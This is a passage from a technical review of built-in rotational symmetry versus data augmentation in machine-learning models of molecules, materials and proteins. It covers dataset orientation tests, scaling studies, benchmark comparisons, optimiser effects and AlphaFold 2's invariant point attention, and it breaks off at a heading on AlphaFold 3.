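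Phase transitions have the same structure. Above 403 kelvin, barium titanate is a cubic crystal in which each titanium atom sits at the centre of a cage of six oxygen atoms. Below that temperature, the titanium moves off centre. The cubic crystal has 48 rotations and reflections, and the distorted one keeps eight of them, so there are 48/8 = 6 equivalent distortions, one towards each oxygen. Physicists call this *spontaneous* symmetry breaking, because the laws are symmetric and no outside field selects the outcome. A constrained model trained with squared error predicts the average of the six distortions, which leaves the titanium at the centre.

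The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) gives two ways to interpret data in which the outcome is less symmetric than the input. The input may lack information that determines the outcome, or the possible outcomes may all be equally valid.

Smidt and colleagues found missing information by giving the network extra directional inputs, initially zero, and adjusting them with the gradient of the loss. The gradient depends on the target as well as the input, so it can have the target's lower symmetry. For the square, the inputs they recovered included a pattern proportional to x² − y², which distinguishes x from y but keeps all the symmetries of the rectangle. They also applied the method to the tilting of oxygen cages in perovskites, the family of crystals that includes barium titanate. The learned inputs gave a rotation axis for each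 cage, in the arrangement that crystallographers had already derived.

Relaxed weights can supply this information too. Wang, Hofgard and colleagues started a network with equal weights for all 48 symmetries of cubic barium titanate and trained it to output one distorted crystal. After training, only the eight symmetries of the distorted crystal still had the same weight as the "do nothing" symmetry. They warn that the method may fail if the data contain several equally probable outcomes, in which case a model has to produce a set of outcomes.

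Generative models can produce asymmetric outputs from symmetric inputs by starting from random noise. *Equivariant Flow Matching for Symmetry-Breaking Bifurcation Problems* (2025) models a straight beam that buckles to the left or right under compression. The model makes both directions equally likely, but each sample can buckle to one side. *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (2024), whose examples include barium titanate, instead gives the network an input chosen from a set of symmetry-breaking objects, and different choices lead to different outcomes.

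### Testing whether a dataset prefers some poses

Distributional breaking is harder to notice, because the labels obey the symmetry perfectly. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, measure it with a classifier:

1. Split the dataset in half and randomly rotate every example in one half.
2. Train a small network to distinguish rotated examples from original ones.
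3. Measure its accuracy on examples not used in training.

If every pose is equally common, rotation doesn't change the distribution, and a classifier trained to tell original images from randomly rotated ones can do no better than 50%. If every image is upright and the group consists of the four quarter turns, the best classifier labels upright images "original" and all others "rotated". It is right about every original image and about three-quarters of the rotated ones, since a quarter of the random turns leave the image upright, so its accuracy is ½ × 1 + ½ × ¾ = 0.875. If two of the four poses were equally common and the others never occurred, the ideal accuracy would be 0.75. If the group contains all rotations in space, a random rotation almost never reproduces the original pose, so the ideal accuracy for a single fixed pose is 100%.

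On handwritten digits with quarter turns, the test gave 87.5%, exactly the value expected if every digit appears in one fixed pose. The table shows results for rotations in three dimensions.

| Dataset | Score |
|---|---|
| QM9, small organic molecules | 98.3% |
| MD17, snapshots from a simulation of aspirin | 97.9% |
| MD17, snapshots from a simulation of ethanol | 79.8% |
| OC20, molecules on catalyst surfaces | 99.3% |
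| OC20, the molecules without the surfaces | 96.5% |
| ModelNet40, digital models of everyday objects | 93.9% |

These preferred orientations have mostly practical causes. The commercial program that generated QM9's structures can align molecules by default, OC20's surfaces all lie in the x–y plane, and the usual version of ModelNet40 is pre-aligned. The MD17 scores probably reflect the simulations' starting positions and the shapes of the molecules.

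A score close to 100% could come from a single favoured pose or from two or three, since either would be easy to recognise among all rotations. The same test works for other symmetries. For crystals written as text for a language model, a classifier could tell the original order of the atoms from a shuffled one 95% of the time. An earlier study found that shuffling the atoms made such a model generate worse crystals, even though the order has no physical meaning.

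### What unequal poses do to linear regression

When all poses are equally likely, averaging a trained model over the group can't raise its expected squared error. Lawrence and colleagues studied linear regression without that condition. Suppose there are 23 training examples and the label is x₁ + x₂ plus noise of variance 1, so swapping the two inputs doesn't change the expected label. The table gives the expected test error on top of the noise, calculated from their formulas.

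| Method | x₁ and x₂ vary equally | x₁ varies ten times as much as x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Least squares, averaged over the swap afterwards | 0.05 | 1.28 |
| Least squares on both orders of every example | 0.048 | 0.048 |

In the right-hand column, x₂ hardly varies, so the fit estimates its weight poorly. Before averaging, this does little harm because the weight multiplies only small values. Averaging gives both inputs the mean of the two weights, so the error in x₂'s weight also affects the weight on x₁, which takes large values. As the variation in x₂ shrinks towards zero, the error of the averaged model grows without limit.

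Data augmentation avoids this problem because it fits a single weight to the sum from the start. The expected error is σ²d/(n − d − 1) for ordinary least squares and σ²d₀/(n − d₀ − 1) for augmentation, where σ² is the noise variance, d is the number of inputs, n is the number of examples and d₀ is the number of directions in weight space that the symmetry permits. Because d₀ is never larger than d, augmentation never raises the expected error when n is greater than d + 1, however unequal the poses are.

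Augmentation can hurt when a model has more parameters than examples. A feature that changes under the symmetry can still help predict an invariant label if it is strongly correlated with an invariant feature, and augmentation prevents the model from using it. In a simulation by Lawrence and colleagues with 100 examples and 500 parameters, augmentation raised the error when the correlations were strong. Neural networks often have more parameters than examples, so this case may be more relevant to them, though the theorem covers only linear models.

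Constrained networks discard the same information. Lawrence and colleagues proved that rotating each training example and its label by any amount doesn't change the sequence of weights a constrained network passes through during gradient descent. The network therefore can't learn anything from the poses in which examples usually appear.

### Oriented molecules that still benefit from rotation

Lawrence and colleagues found that augmentation helped or did no significant harm for nearly all of QM9's twelve properties, even though the results above suggest it should harm predictions on such a strongly oriented dataset, at least when the test molecules have the usual poses too. The table shows average errors on unrotated test molecules for a transformer trained with and without random rotations, and for a constrained network of similar size.

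| Property | No augmentation | Augmentation | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dipole moment (debye) | 0.275 | 0.245 | 0.131 |
| Energy of the highest occupied electron orbital (eV) | 0.108 | 0.095 | 0.099 |
| Gap to the lowest empty orbital (eV) | 0.181 | 0.172 | 0.151 |
| Polarisability (cubic bohr) | 0.482 | 0.482 | 0.373 |
| Zero-point vibrational energy (eV) | 0.0110 | 0.0121 | 0.0091 |
| Enthalpy (eV) | 5.2 | 6.2 | 11 |
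| Free energy (eV) | 5.5 | 7.0 | 12.6 |

Augmentation clearly lowered the error for the three properties at the top of the table and for the energy of the lowest empty orbital. It raised the error for the zero-point energy by 10%. The average error also rose for enthalpy, free energy and the internal energy at absolute zero, but the unaugmented results for these varied by more than 2 eV between runs, so the differences may be noise. The constrained network did much worse on these total energies. All the networks were small, with about 800,000 parameters, and far from the best available on QM9.

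ModelNet40 gave the opposite result. The transformer classified 78.1% of unrotated objects correctly when trained without augmentation, compared with 62.0% when trained on random rotations and 60.1% for the constrained network. The difference may depend on whether the pose contains information about the label. To test this, Lawrence and colleagues trained a small network to predict the label from an estimate of the pose alone. On ModelNet40 it reached 12.5% accuracy, compared with 8.9% when they randomly rotated the objects first. On the three QM9 properties they report, the pose reduced the error by only 2% to 5%.

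A control experiment supports this explanation. On QM7b, another set of small molecules, the constrained network predicted dipole moments with an error of 0.041 atomic units, compared with 0.100 for the unaugmented transformer. When Lawrence and colleagues rotated every molecule so that its dipole lay along the z axis, the transformer's error fell to 0.037, while the constrained network's stayed at 0.041.

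This explains why symmetry can hurt, but not why it helps on QM9's usual poses. It may help because networks process small groups of atoms, which point in many directions even when the whole molecules are aligned. When Lawrence and colleagues cut QM9 molecules into fragments, each an atom and its bonded neighbours, the classifier score fell from 98.3% to 65.9%. A network that handles a fragment correctly in every orientation can learn from all its occurrences, as image networks may do with edges and textures. However, ModelNet40's score also fell, from 96.6% for whole objects to 55.6% for groups of ten neighbouring points, and symmetry still hurt there. Lawrence and colleagues say a causal link is hard to establish.

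### One design with more and less symmetry

The networks in these comparisons differ in more than their symmetry. Vadgama and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of symmetry by comparing versions of a single design, Rapidash. One version shares weights only across shifts. Another also builds in rotational symmetry but uses only distances between points. A third builds in rotational symmetry and stores its features for a set of directions at each point, which lets it represent angles.

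The table compares the three on QM9 dipole moments and on ShapeNet, a collection of aligned three-dimensional objects where the task is to label each point with the part it belongs to. The ShapeNet score measures overlap with the correct parts, and 100 is perfect.

| Version | QM9 dipole error (thousandths of a debye) | ShapeNet, usual poses | ShapeNet, random rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts only | 22.1 | 85.2 | 31.6 |
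| Shifts and rotations, distances only | 17.4 | 79.1 | 79.1 |
| Shifts and rotations, with directions | 10.4 | 84.3 | 84.2 |
| The same, with a reference frame as input | not reported | 85.4 | 85.4 |

On molecules, building in rotational symmetry helped even though QM9's poses are strongly aligned, and representing directions helped further. The version with directions generated stable molecules 93.1% of the time, compared with 81.6% for the version with only translational symmetry. On ShapeNet's usual poses, building in rotational symmetry using only distances lowered the score by six points, so some of the apparent harm from a symmetry constraint can come from a model that represents too little geometry.

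In the last row, the network also receives three axes that mark the object's standard pose, just as a model of a molecule can be given an electric field. The network can then use the orientation while remaining exactly equivariant. The score stays at 85.4 under random rotations only because the axes turn with the object, so the user has to know how each object was turned.

Vadgama and colleagues also predicted human motion from 200 training examples. On the usual poses, the rotation-equivariant version, which received velocities as vectors, had an error of 4.77. The same design had an error of 4.73 when it received the velocities as plain numbers, which breaks its rotational symmetry. On randomly rotated examples, the equivariant version's error was 4.78 and the other's was 32.47, so testing only on the usual poses would have missed this difference.

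Widening the shift-only version until each pass through the ShapeNet data took about ten times as long barely changed its score, which went from 85.3 to 85.4 on objects in their usual poses and stayed close to 32 on rotated ones. The experiments used a modest computing budget and only convolutional networks, which limits what this result implies for large transformers.

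## Whether built-in symmetry still helps with more data and computation

The networks in the experiments on aligned objects were small, and one of them still didn't learn rotation when it was widened. Researchers disagree about what happens when an unconstrained model also gets far more data and training. Some expect it to learn whatever symmetry it needs. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh connect this view with "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that, in the long run, general methods tend to overtake methods with built-in knowledge.

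chaitjo, in *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?*, adds an argument from hardware. Graphics processors run fastest on dense matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a transformer. The most accurate constrained networks pass high-order features between neighbouring atoms, which takes more memory and runs much more slowly. A transformer can therefore train for many more steps on the same budget.

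Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2025), however, explain in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* why the advantage of a constraint might last. Training narrows down a set of candidate functions. A constrained model starts with only the functions that obey the symmetry, so all of its training can go towards choosing among those. This argument does not depend on data being scarce.

If error follows a power law, extra computation could close the gap between models with built-in symmetry and models without it, keep the ratio of their errors constant, or widen the gap. Researchers have reported results that fit each outcome.

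### Colliding rigid bodies

Brehmer and colleagues simulated scenes in which three to ten solid objects fall and collide. The objects' surfaces are made of triangles, with an average of 5,470 per scene. A network receives the triangles' positions at two moments and predicts their positions at the next. The loss is the mean squared error of the predicted corner positions. Collisions make the task hard because the forces change almost instantly. Rotational symmetry is exact if the direction of gravity rotates with the scene.

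Brehmer and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with GATr, a constrained transformer whose features include 16-component objects that represent points, directions, rotations and shifts. (The jet tagger L-GATr is its Lorentz version.) They kept GATr and the ordinary transformer as alike as possible. Both treat the triangles as an unordered set and predict a single rigid movement for each object.

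The number of operations in training is approximately

C = ξ × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of triangles the network processes, counting repeats. The factor ξ is 6 for the ordinary transformer and about 61 for GATr, which uses each weight more often. For budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, Brehmer and colleagues trained networks of several sizes, fitted the loss as a sum of one power law in N and another in D, and calculated the best loss each design could reach:

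- ordinary transformer: 1.03 / C^0.268
- constrained transformer: 0.14 / C^0.236

At 10¹⁸ operations, the first formula gives 1.03 × 10^(−4.82) = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ and the second gives 0.14 × 10^(−4.25) = 0.79 × 10⁻⁵, which is 0.51 times the first. The table shows the same calculation for the other budgets.

| Operations | Ordinary (× 10⁻⁵) | Constrained (× 10⁻⁵) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 5.3 | 2.3 | 0.44 |
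| 10¹⁷ | 2.9 | 1.4 | 0.48 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

Halving the squared error reduces the typical position error by about 30%. Because the exponents are low, the fitted formula implies that the ordinary transformer would need about 12 times as many operations to match the constrained one's loss at 10¹⁸ operations.

The data don't establish whether the gap would close with more computation. The ratio rises slowly in the table, and the two curves would meet at about 10²⁷ operations if the fitted formulas held indefinitely. But the 95% intervals for the two exponents overlap almost completely (0.213 to 0.284 and 0.212 to 0.267), so the data are also consistent with a gap that never closes. The largest computing budget in the study was about a million times smaller than those of the largest language models of 2024.

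GATr, the constrained transformer, performs better with far fewer parameters. According to the fits, the best model size for 10¹⁸ operations is about 950,000 parameters for the ordinary transformer and about 90,000 for GATr, with both processing roughly 1.8 × 10¹¹ triangles. With ten times as many operations, the ordinary transformer should double in size and train five times as long, whereas GATr should become nearly five times larger and train twice as long. This may be because GATr can represent free fall with very few features but needs many ordinary ones to model collisions, which account for most of the remaining error.

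Brehmer and colleagues then fixed the computation at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the number of different training examples. When there were few examples and the network saw each one thousands of times, the ordinary transformer did much worse than GATr, but training it on shifted and rotated copies of the examples closed the gap. When data were so plentiful that the network saw each example only once, the copies made no difference, and GATr kept its twofold advantage.

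### Four networks on 34 million molecules

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh asked the same question about interatomic potentials and found that the gap widens. They trained networks for one pass over 34 million neutral molecules, about 920 million atoms in all, from the Open Molecules 2025 dataset. The networks predicted energies and forces directly, and the loss combined the errors in both.

The researchers trained an unconstrained message-passing network, which receives the raw vectors between neighbouring atoms, and three constrained networks: a version of EGNN with many vectors per atom, GemNet-OC (a variant of GemNet), and eSEN with features up to order 4. They widened each design step by step until it filled the 40 gigabytes of memory on a single graphics processor.

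The table gives the fitted exponents and the loss the fits predict at 1, 10 and 100 PFLOPs (one PFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations).

| Network | Largest size | Exponent for data | Exponent for computation | Loss at 1 PFLOP | At 10 | At 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 79 million | 0.31 | 0.142 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| EGNN | 63 million | 0.39 | 0.173 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| GemNet-OC | 8.3 million | 0.50 | 0.255 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
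| eSEN | 3.7 million | 0.75 | 0.403 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The exponents for computation are lower because extra computation has to cover both a larger model and more data. If α is the exponent for parameters and β the exponent for data, the exponent for computation is αβ/(α + β), or about half of either when the two are similar. They were similar for all four networks, so it was best to enlarge the model and the dataset at about the same rate.

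eSEN's loss is 0.703/0.928 = 76% of the unconstrained network's at 1 PFLOP. Ten times the computation divides eSEN's loss by 10^0.403 = 2.53 and the unconstrained network's by 10^0.142 = 1.39, so at 10 PFLOPs the ratio is 42%. At 100 PFLOPs it is 23%. To match eSEN's loss at 1 PFLOP, the unconstrained network would need about 7 PFLOPs. To match its loss at 10 PFLOPs, it would need nearly 5,000, which is more than ten times the largest unconstrained run.

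The gap also widened when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured computation in hours on identical graphics processors, which accounts for the slower operations of constrained networks. It persisted on a more varied set of four million structures that included metal complexes and biomolecules.

### Penalties, augmentation and averaging

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried three ways of giving the unconstrained network the symmetry without changing its architecture. None improved its exponent for computation.

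- They added a symmetry penalty, which asked the network to predict the energies and forces of five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The exponent for data rose slightly and the exponent for parameters fell, and the exponent for computation stayed the same. Since the penalty multiplies the operations by six, the fitted law implies a loss about 6^0.142 = 1.29 times higher on the same budget.
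- They trained on 1% of the molecules for 100 passes. Without augmentation, the network eventually overfitted and its loss left the power law. With random rotations, it returned to nearly the same law as in the single-pass runs. Augmented copies were therefore about as useful as new molecules, but no more so. eSEN also kept its own law, so the gap went on growing.
- They averaged the trained network's predictions over random rotations. The loss fell slightly, and using more than about 32 rotations gave no further gain.

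The small gain from averaging suggests that the unconstrained network's main problem was its average prediction, which more rotations can't repair.

The penalty result seems to conflict with TransIP, whose penalty on internal features cut force errors by a large factor. But TransIP used a different penalty and compared models trained for the same number of passes through the data, not the same number of operations. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh acknowledge that another penalty might scale differently.

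### Differences other than symmetry

EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all obey rotational symmetry exactly, yet their exponents for computation range from 0.173 to 0.403. The difference between the unconstrained network, at 0.142, and EGNN, at 0.173, is much smaller. Most of the spread in the table is therefore among constrained networks, and must come from the amount of geometric detail they represent or from other features of their design. The improvement in eSEN's exponent at higher tensor orders is also a difference between constrained models.

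The theory of kernel methods predicts a much smaller effect from symmetry alone. An average molecule in the dataset has 27 atoms and so 81 coordinates. Rotations have three parameters, and removing three dimensions out of about 80 would raise the exponent by around 4%. The measured exponent for data is 26% higher for EGNN than for the unconstrained network, and more than twice as high for eSEN. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that symmetry must do more than lower the dimension, and call for a theory to explain it. However, much of the difference may not be due to symmetry.

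The networks differed in many ways that could affect the results. The unconstrained one had five layers, because adding more made it worse, while EGNN and eSEN had twelve. GemNet-OC used a cutoff of 10 Å, compared with 6 Å for the others. The unconstrained design was also simple, and a stronger one might have a better exponent. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that an ordinary transformer given raw atomic coordinates stopped improving almost immediately, but the TransIP study trained transformers successfully on molecules from the same collection after subtracting each molecule's average position.

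The two networks in the rigid-body study were more closely matched, and their exponents were nearly equal. This comparison isn't a perfect control either, because GATr's features suit moving solid objects particularly well. Brehmer and colleagues also note that neither of their transformers was as accurate as networks designed specifically for the task.

### An unconstrained potential with 730 million parameters

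The best evidence for the other side comes from PET, the unconstrained potential that learns rotational symmetry through data augmentation. Bigi and colleagues scaled it up to 730 million parameters, about nine times as many as the largest unconstrained network in the molecular scaling study. It runs faster than its parameter count suggests. A structure has 30 to 50 times as many pairs of neighbours as atoms, so most of the computation goes into the features of pairs. Bigi and colleagues made the features of single atoms four times as wide as those of pairs, which added many parameters but hardly any computation.

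PET was trained on 113 million structures of inorganic materials and tested on Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for crystals. It scored 0.924 on F1, which combines the share of a model's "stable" predictions that are correct with the share of stable crystals that it finds. The symmetry-constrained eSEN scored 0.925. PET was better at predicting how crystals conduct heat, which depends on their vibrations, with an error of 0.119 against eSEN's 0.170. PET's predictions were averaged over rotations for these results.

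Bigi and colleagues also trained two versions of PET, with 14 million and 190 million parameters, on SPICE, a collection of drug-like molecules, peptides and water clusters. The table shows energy errors in meV per atom, followed by force errors in meV/Å.

| Test molecules | eSEN, small | PET, small | eSEN, large | PET, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-like molecules (PubChem) | 0.22 / 6.10 | 0.19 / 6.79 | 0.15 / 4.21 | 0.09 / 3.53 |
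| Pairs of small molecules | 0.20 / 2.77 | 0.18 / 2.17 | 0.15 / 2.12 | 0.12 / 1.20 |
| Dipeptides | 0.10 / 3.04 | 0.11 / 3.58 | 0.07 / 2.00 | 0.05 / 1.55 |
| Amino acids in water | 0.30 / 5.76 | 0.36 / 8.78 | 0.25 / 3.68 | 0.17 / 4.37 |
| Water | 0.24 / 3.88 | 0.27 / 6.11 | 0.15 / 2.50 | 0.13 / 3.05 |

Among the large models, PET had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven groups of test molecules, including two not shown, and lower force errors on five. Among the small models, eSEN had lower force errors on six. So PET gained more from scaling up, the opposite of the pattern in the molecular scaling study. But the two families' model sizes don't match, so the table can't be used to estimate a scaling exponent.

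PET made 300 passes through SPICE, three times as many as eSEN. Bigi and colleagues argue that PET needed more passes because it has to learn the symmetry. They estimate that training the two models took about the same total computation because PET runs faster, but they based this on prediction speeds and had no training times for eSEN.

Bigi and colleagues suggest that a network that has already learned rotation doesn't have to learn it again. They first trained PET on a large materials dataset and then on one more than a thousand times smaller. The pretrained network came close to its final accuracy on the small dataset in 30 passes, compared with 700 or more for the same network starting from random weights, and its errors were about half as large. The faster training could also come from everything else the network learned about atoms, and they did not run the same test on a network with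 built-in symmetry.

### Orb, UMA and the leaderboard in late 2026

Orb-v3, from the company Orbital Materials, is also unconstrained. According to Lysogorskiy and colleagues, its training penalises changes in the predicted energy under very small rotations. Bigi and colleagues compared Orb-v3 with PET and several constrained potentials on LAMBench, which scores accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 0 to 1.

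| Potential | Rotational symmetry | Molecules | Inorganic materials | Catalysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PET (forces from the energy) | Learned | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Orb-v3 | Learned | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| DPA-3.1 | Built in | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| GRACE, two layers | Built in | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| MACE-MPA-0 | Built in | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.62 |

These scores allow only a rough comparison. The quantum calculations behind the test data used different settings from those behind most of the training data, which adds errors that no model could avoid. DPA-3.1 also had catalysis data in its training set. Even so, the two unconstrained potentials did at least as well as most constrained ones on data unlike their training data, including molecules, which PET was not trained on here.

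Constrained models can also be made large, as with UMA, a family of potentials from Meta. Lysogorskiy and colleagues describe it as a version of eSEN with several sets of weights, which it mixes once per structure according to the structure's overall properties. It therefore keeps eSEN's rotational features while training on several large datasets of different kinds. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh report that UMA's developers found it best to enlarge the model faster than the dataset, which agrees with the result for GATr but not with Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's own.

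EPFL, the Swiss university where researchers developed PET, announced in *A New Reference Model for Machine-Learning–Driven Materials Discovery* (February 2026) that the 730-million-parameter version of PET had reached first place on the crystal benchmark. By late November it was eighth, behind seven models that had all joined since April. The table shows some of the entries.

| Potential | Rotational symmetry | Parameters | F1 | Error in heat conduction | Combined score |
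|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA-4.1-Max | Built in | 99 million | 0.933 | 0.090 | 0.910 |
| EquiformerV3 | Built in | 30 million | 0.931 | 0.118 | 0.902 |
| GRACE, three layers | Built in | 42 million | 0.925 | 0.121 | 0.900 |
| PET | Learned | 730 million | 0.924 | 0.119 | 0.898 |
| eSEN | Built in | 30 million | 0.925 | 0.170 | 0.888 |
| NequIP, extra large | Built in | 32 million | 0.906 | 0.125 | 0.886 |
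| Orb-v3 | Learned | 26 million | 0.905 | 0.210 | 0.861 |

All of these models except Orb-v3 trained on the same 113 million structures, so differences in training data do not confound comparisons among the rest. Constrained models rank highest among them, but PET's combined score is only 0.012 below the best. The list of 49 models did not include UMA.

The leaderboard also shows roughly how each kind of model benefits from data. The F1 of the large version of NequIP rose from 0.761 when trained on 1.6 million structures to 0.893 when trained on 113 million. The F1 of the older, unconstrained Orb-v2 rose from 0.765 with the same 1.6 million structures to 0.880 with 32 million. The two models' scores were nearly equal on the smaller training set and rose by similar amounts, but these comparisons don't control for the many other differences between the models.

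A leaderboard records the best result each group achieved with its own design, training schedule and budget, whereas the scaling studies hold those choices as constant as possible. If a constraint saves computation, as in the rigid-body study, a group can make up for its absence with longer training or a faster network, and the two models will then have almost the same score. Very large pre-trained jet taggers also closed the gap in this way. The top scores are also close together, even though DPA-4.1-Max has less than a seventh of PET's parameters.

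### Operations and hours

Which model looks more efficient can depend on the measure used. chaitjo reports that Erik Bekkers, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, pointed to results in which constrained networks scaled better than unconstrained ones with the same number of parameters. chaitjo answered that operations or hours would be a fairer measure. A constrained network reuses its weights, so it performs more operations per parameter, about ten times as many in GATr's case.

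Counting operations corrects for that but not for how fast the hardware runs them. In the rigid-body study, training times could differ by up to a factor of ten between networks with the same number of operations, because GATr's code uses many small operations and had to wait for the CPU. Such a slowdown would cancel most of the 12-fold reduction in operations calculated above. Brehmer and colleagues prefer to count operations because the count doesn't depend on current software, and they expect training times to match it more closely as the code improves.

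Lysogorskiy and colleagues attribute part of the move towards attention to slow memory access on current hardware. But constrained networks have also become much faster:

- Code written for specific processors runs GRACE models about five times faster than the general-purpose version, with the same accuracy.
- A two-layer GRACE model whose settings they chose for speed came within 10% of the error of their most accurate two-layer model in about a quarter of the time.
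- A single-layer model needed only 0.5% of the time, or 0.03 microseconds per atom per step, but had about three times the error.

A fivefold speedup from software alone is larger than many of the speed differences between constrained and unconstrained designs, so speed comparisons can quickly go out of date. Bigi and colleagues also expect further tuning to shift the balance, in either direction.

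### Harder to optimise

Constrained networks may also perform below their potential because standard training methods don't suit them. *Equivariance Breaks the Learning Rate* (Manolache and Niepert, 2026) traced part of the difficulty to how these networks store their weights. An ordinary layer has a single weight matrix, while a constrained layer has a separate one for each tensor order l. Each matrix mixes the features of its order and applies the same weights to all 2l + 1 components of a feature.

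Most researchers train both kinds of network with Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight separately. At the first step, Adam moves every weight up or down by about the learning rate, so the effect on the whole matrix depends on the pattern of upward and downward movements. For example, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a 16-by-16 matrix, the output for an input of length 1 can change by up to 0.016 if every weight moves up. If the pattern spreads the effect as evenly as possible, the output can change by only 0.004.

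A constrained layer can contain matrices of both kinds, but they share one learning rate. A rate low enough to keep the first matrix stable may make the second learn too slowly, and changing the rate scales the updates to both by the same factor. Manolache and Niepert call this a *step size mismatch*. In a small test problem, the mismatch grew with the width of a constrained network but stayed nearly constant in an ordinary network of matching width. If this also happens in large potentials, the disadvantage of constrained models would increase with scale.

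To fix this, they divide each matrix's update by a measure of its overall size, so that the learning rate alone sets how far the matrix moves. The network remains exactly equivariant. They tested this by predicting a rotation-invariant property of 16 random points. The table shows the average test loss for constrained networks, which have equal numbers of vector and scalar features.

| Features of each kind | Adam | Adam with normalised updates | The same, with retuned momentum | Muon |
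|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.654 | 0.674 | 0.634 |
| 64 | 0.449 | 0.419 | 0.376 | 0.394 |
| 256 | 0.230 | 0.178 | 0.121 | 0.224 |

Normalisation made little difference for the narrowest network but cut the loss of the widest by 23%, or by 47% with retuned momentum settings, which control how much past steps influence the next. On more realistic tasks, including predicting forces on molecules with NequIP, normalisation generally improved on Adam. However, it closed only part of the gap between Adam and Muon, a newer method that controls the size of each matrix update differently.

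Earlier studies had attributed the difficulty in training to the constraint itself. Manolache and Niepert cite a 2025 result by Xie and Smidt that, under particular conditions, the geometry of a constrained network's weights can prevent training from reaching the best solution. Other researchers have loosened the constraint during training for this reason. Normalisation helps while keeping the constraint, so some of the difficulty must come from the training method. The training method can't explain all of it, and a 2026 comparison by Harari and colleagues found that the gains from newer optimisers depend on the architecture.

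Both scaling studies trained their networks with Adam or a close relative, which may have led them to underestimate constrained networks, though neither study tested this. DPA-4 was trained with Muon, applied separately to the mixing matrices of each tensor order. Its successor, DPA-4.1, led the crystal benchmark in late November 2026, although the published scores don't separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the design.

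## Protein structure prediction and molecule generation

A model that predicts or generates a structure can output it in any pose, so it may need less built-in symmetry than an interatomic potential, which has to give the right forces for whatever pose a simulation supplies. The best-known example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Its second version had rotational symmetry built in, but its third version did not.

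### A frame for every residue

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called *residues* once joined, that folds into a particular shape. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that around 100,000 proteins have known structures, compared with billions of known sequences. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape in two stages. A large network, the trunk, compares the protein's sequence with those of related proteins and computes features for each pair of residues. A smaller structure module then turns these features into positions.

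The structure module treats each residue as a rigid body with a position t and a rotation R, together called its *frame*. A point p in the residue's own coordinates lies at Rp + t in the coordinates shared by the whole protein. All the frames start at the origin, facing the same way, and the module improves them in eight rounds of *invariant point attention*:

1. Each residue computes a few "query" points and "key" points in its own coordinates, and the module converts them to the shared ones.
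2. The further residue A's query points lie from residue B's key points, the less A's features draw on B's.
3. Each residue also computes "value" points. A receives a weighted average of these and converts it back to its own coordinates.
4. From the result, the module computes a small shift and turn for each residue and applies them in that residue's own frame.

The table shows one pair of points in the plane as the whole protein rotates 90 degrees anticlockwise and then moves 10 units to the right.

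| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Residue A: position and direction | (0, 0), 0° | (10, 0), 90° |
| A's query point, (2, 0) in its own frame | (2, 0) | (10, 2) |
| Residue B: position and direction | (3, 1), 90° | (9, 3), 180° |
| B's key point, (1, 0) in its own frame | (3, 2) | (8, 3) |
| Squared distance between the points | 5 | 5 |

Rotating the whole protein by Q and then shifting it by u changes each frame from (R, t) to (QR, Qt + u). Every point p in the shared coordinates moves to Qp + u, so the distances in step 2 stay the same. Converting back to A's own frame in step 3 undoes Q and u. The shifts and turns in step 4 therefore don't depend on the pose, and the new frames rotate and shift with the protein.

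Proteins suit this method because three backbone atoms in every residue define an unambiguous frame. Small molecules have no such standard set of atoms, and when earlier methods computed a pose from an arbitrary set of points, the pose could change abruptly after a slight movement of the points.

The training loss doesn't depend on the pose either. It aligns each predicted frame in turn with the corresponding true frame and measures how far every predicted atom then lies from its true position. This loss distinguishes a protein from its mirror image, whereas a loss based only on distances between atoms does not, because those distances are the same in both. Jumper and colleagues call it the main source of AlphaFold's *chirality*, or handedness. In CASP14, a blind test held in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method.

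### Removing the attention module

Jumper and colleagues retrained AlphaFold 2 without some of its parts and tested the retrained versions on 87 protein domains from CASP14 and 2,261 other protein chains. According to *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, a 2021 blog post by a scientist who reviewed their paper, accuracy hardly changed when they removed invariant point attention. Without it, the network computed each residue's position directly from that residue's features, in one fixed set of coordinates.

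This held only while the network kept *recycling*, which means running again with its own predicted structure as an extra input, up to three more times. Removing both parts lowered accuracy considerably, especially for proteins with few known relatives. According to the post, removing recycling alone also did little harm, although a reader's comment disputes this. The reviewer concludes that the attention module is efficient for its size, since its eight rounds share one set of weights and can replace repeated runs of a 48-block trunk.

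The experiment removed the symmetry along with all the attention that uses three-dimensional positions, so it does not isolate the symmetry's effect, although it is often read as a test of equivariance. It also provides little evidence about robustness to new poses, because the main input is a set of sequences, which have no orientation. The network therefore never receives a rotated version of its input, whereas an interatomic potential does.

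### Raw coordinates in AlphaFold 3

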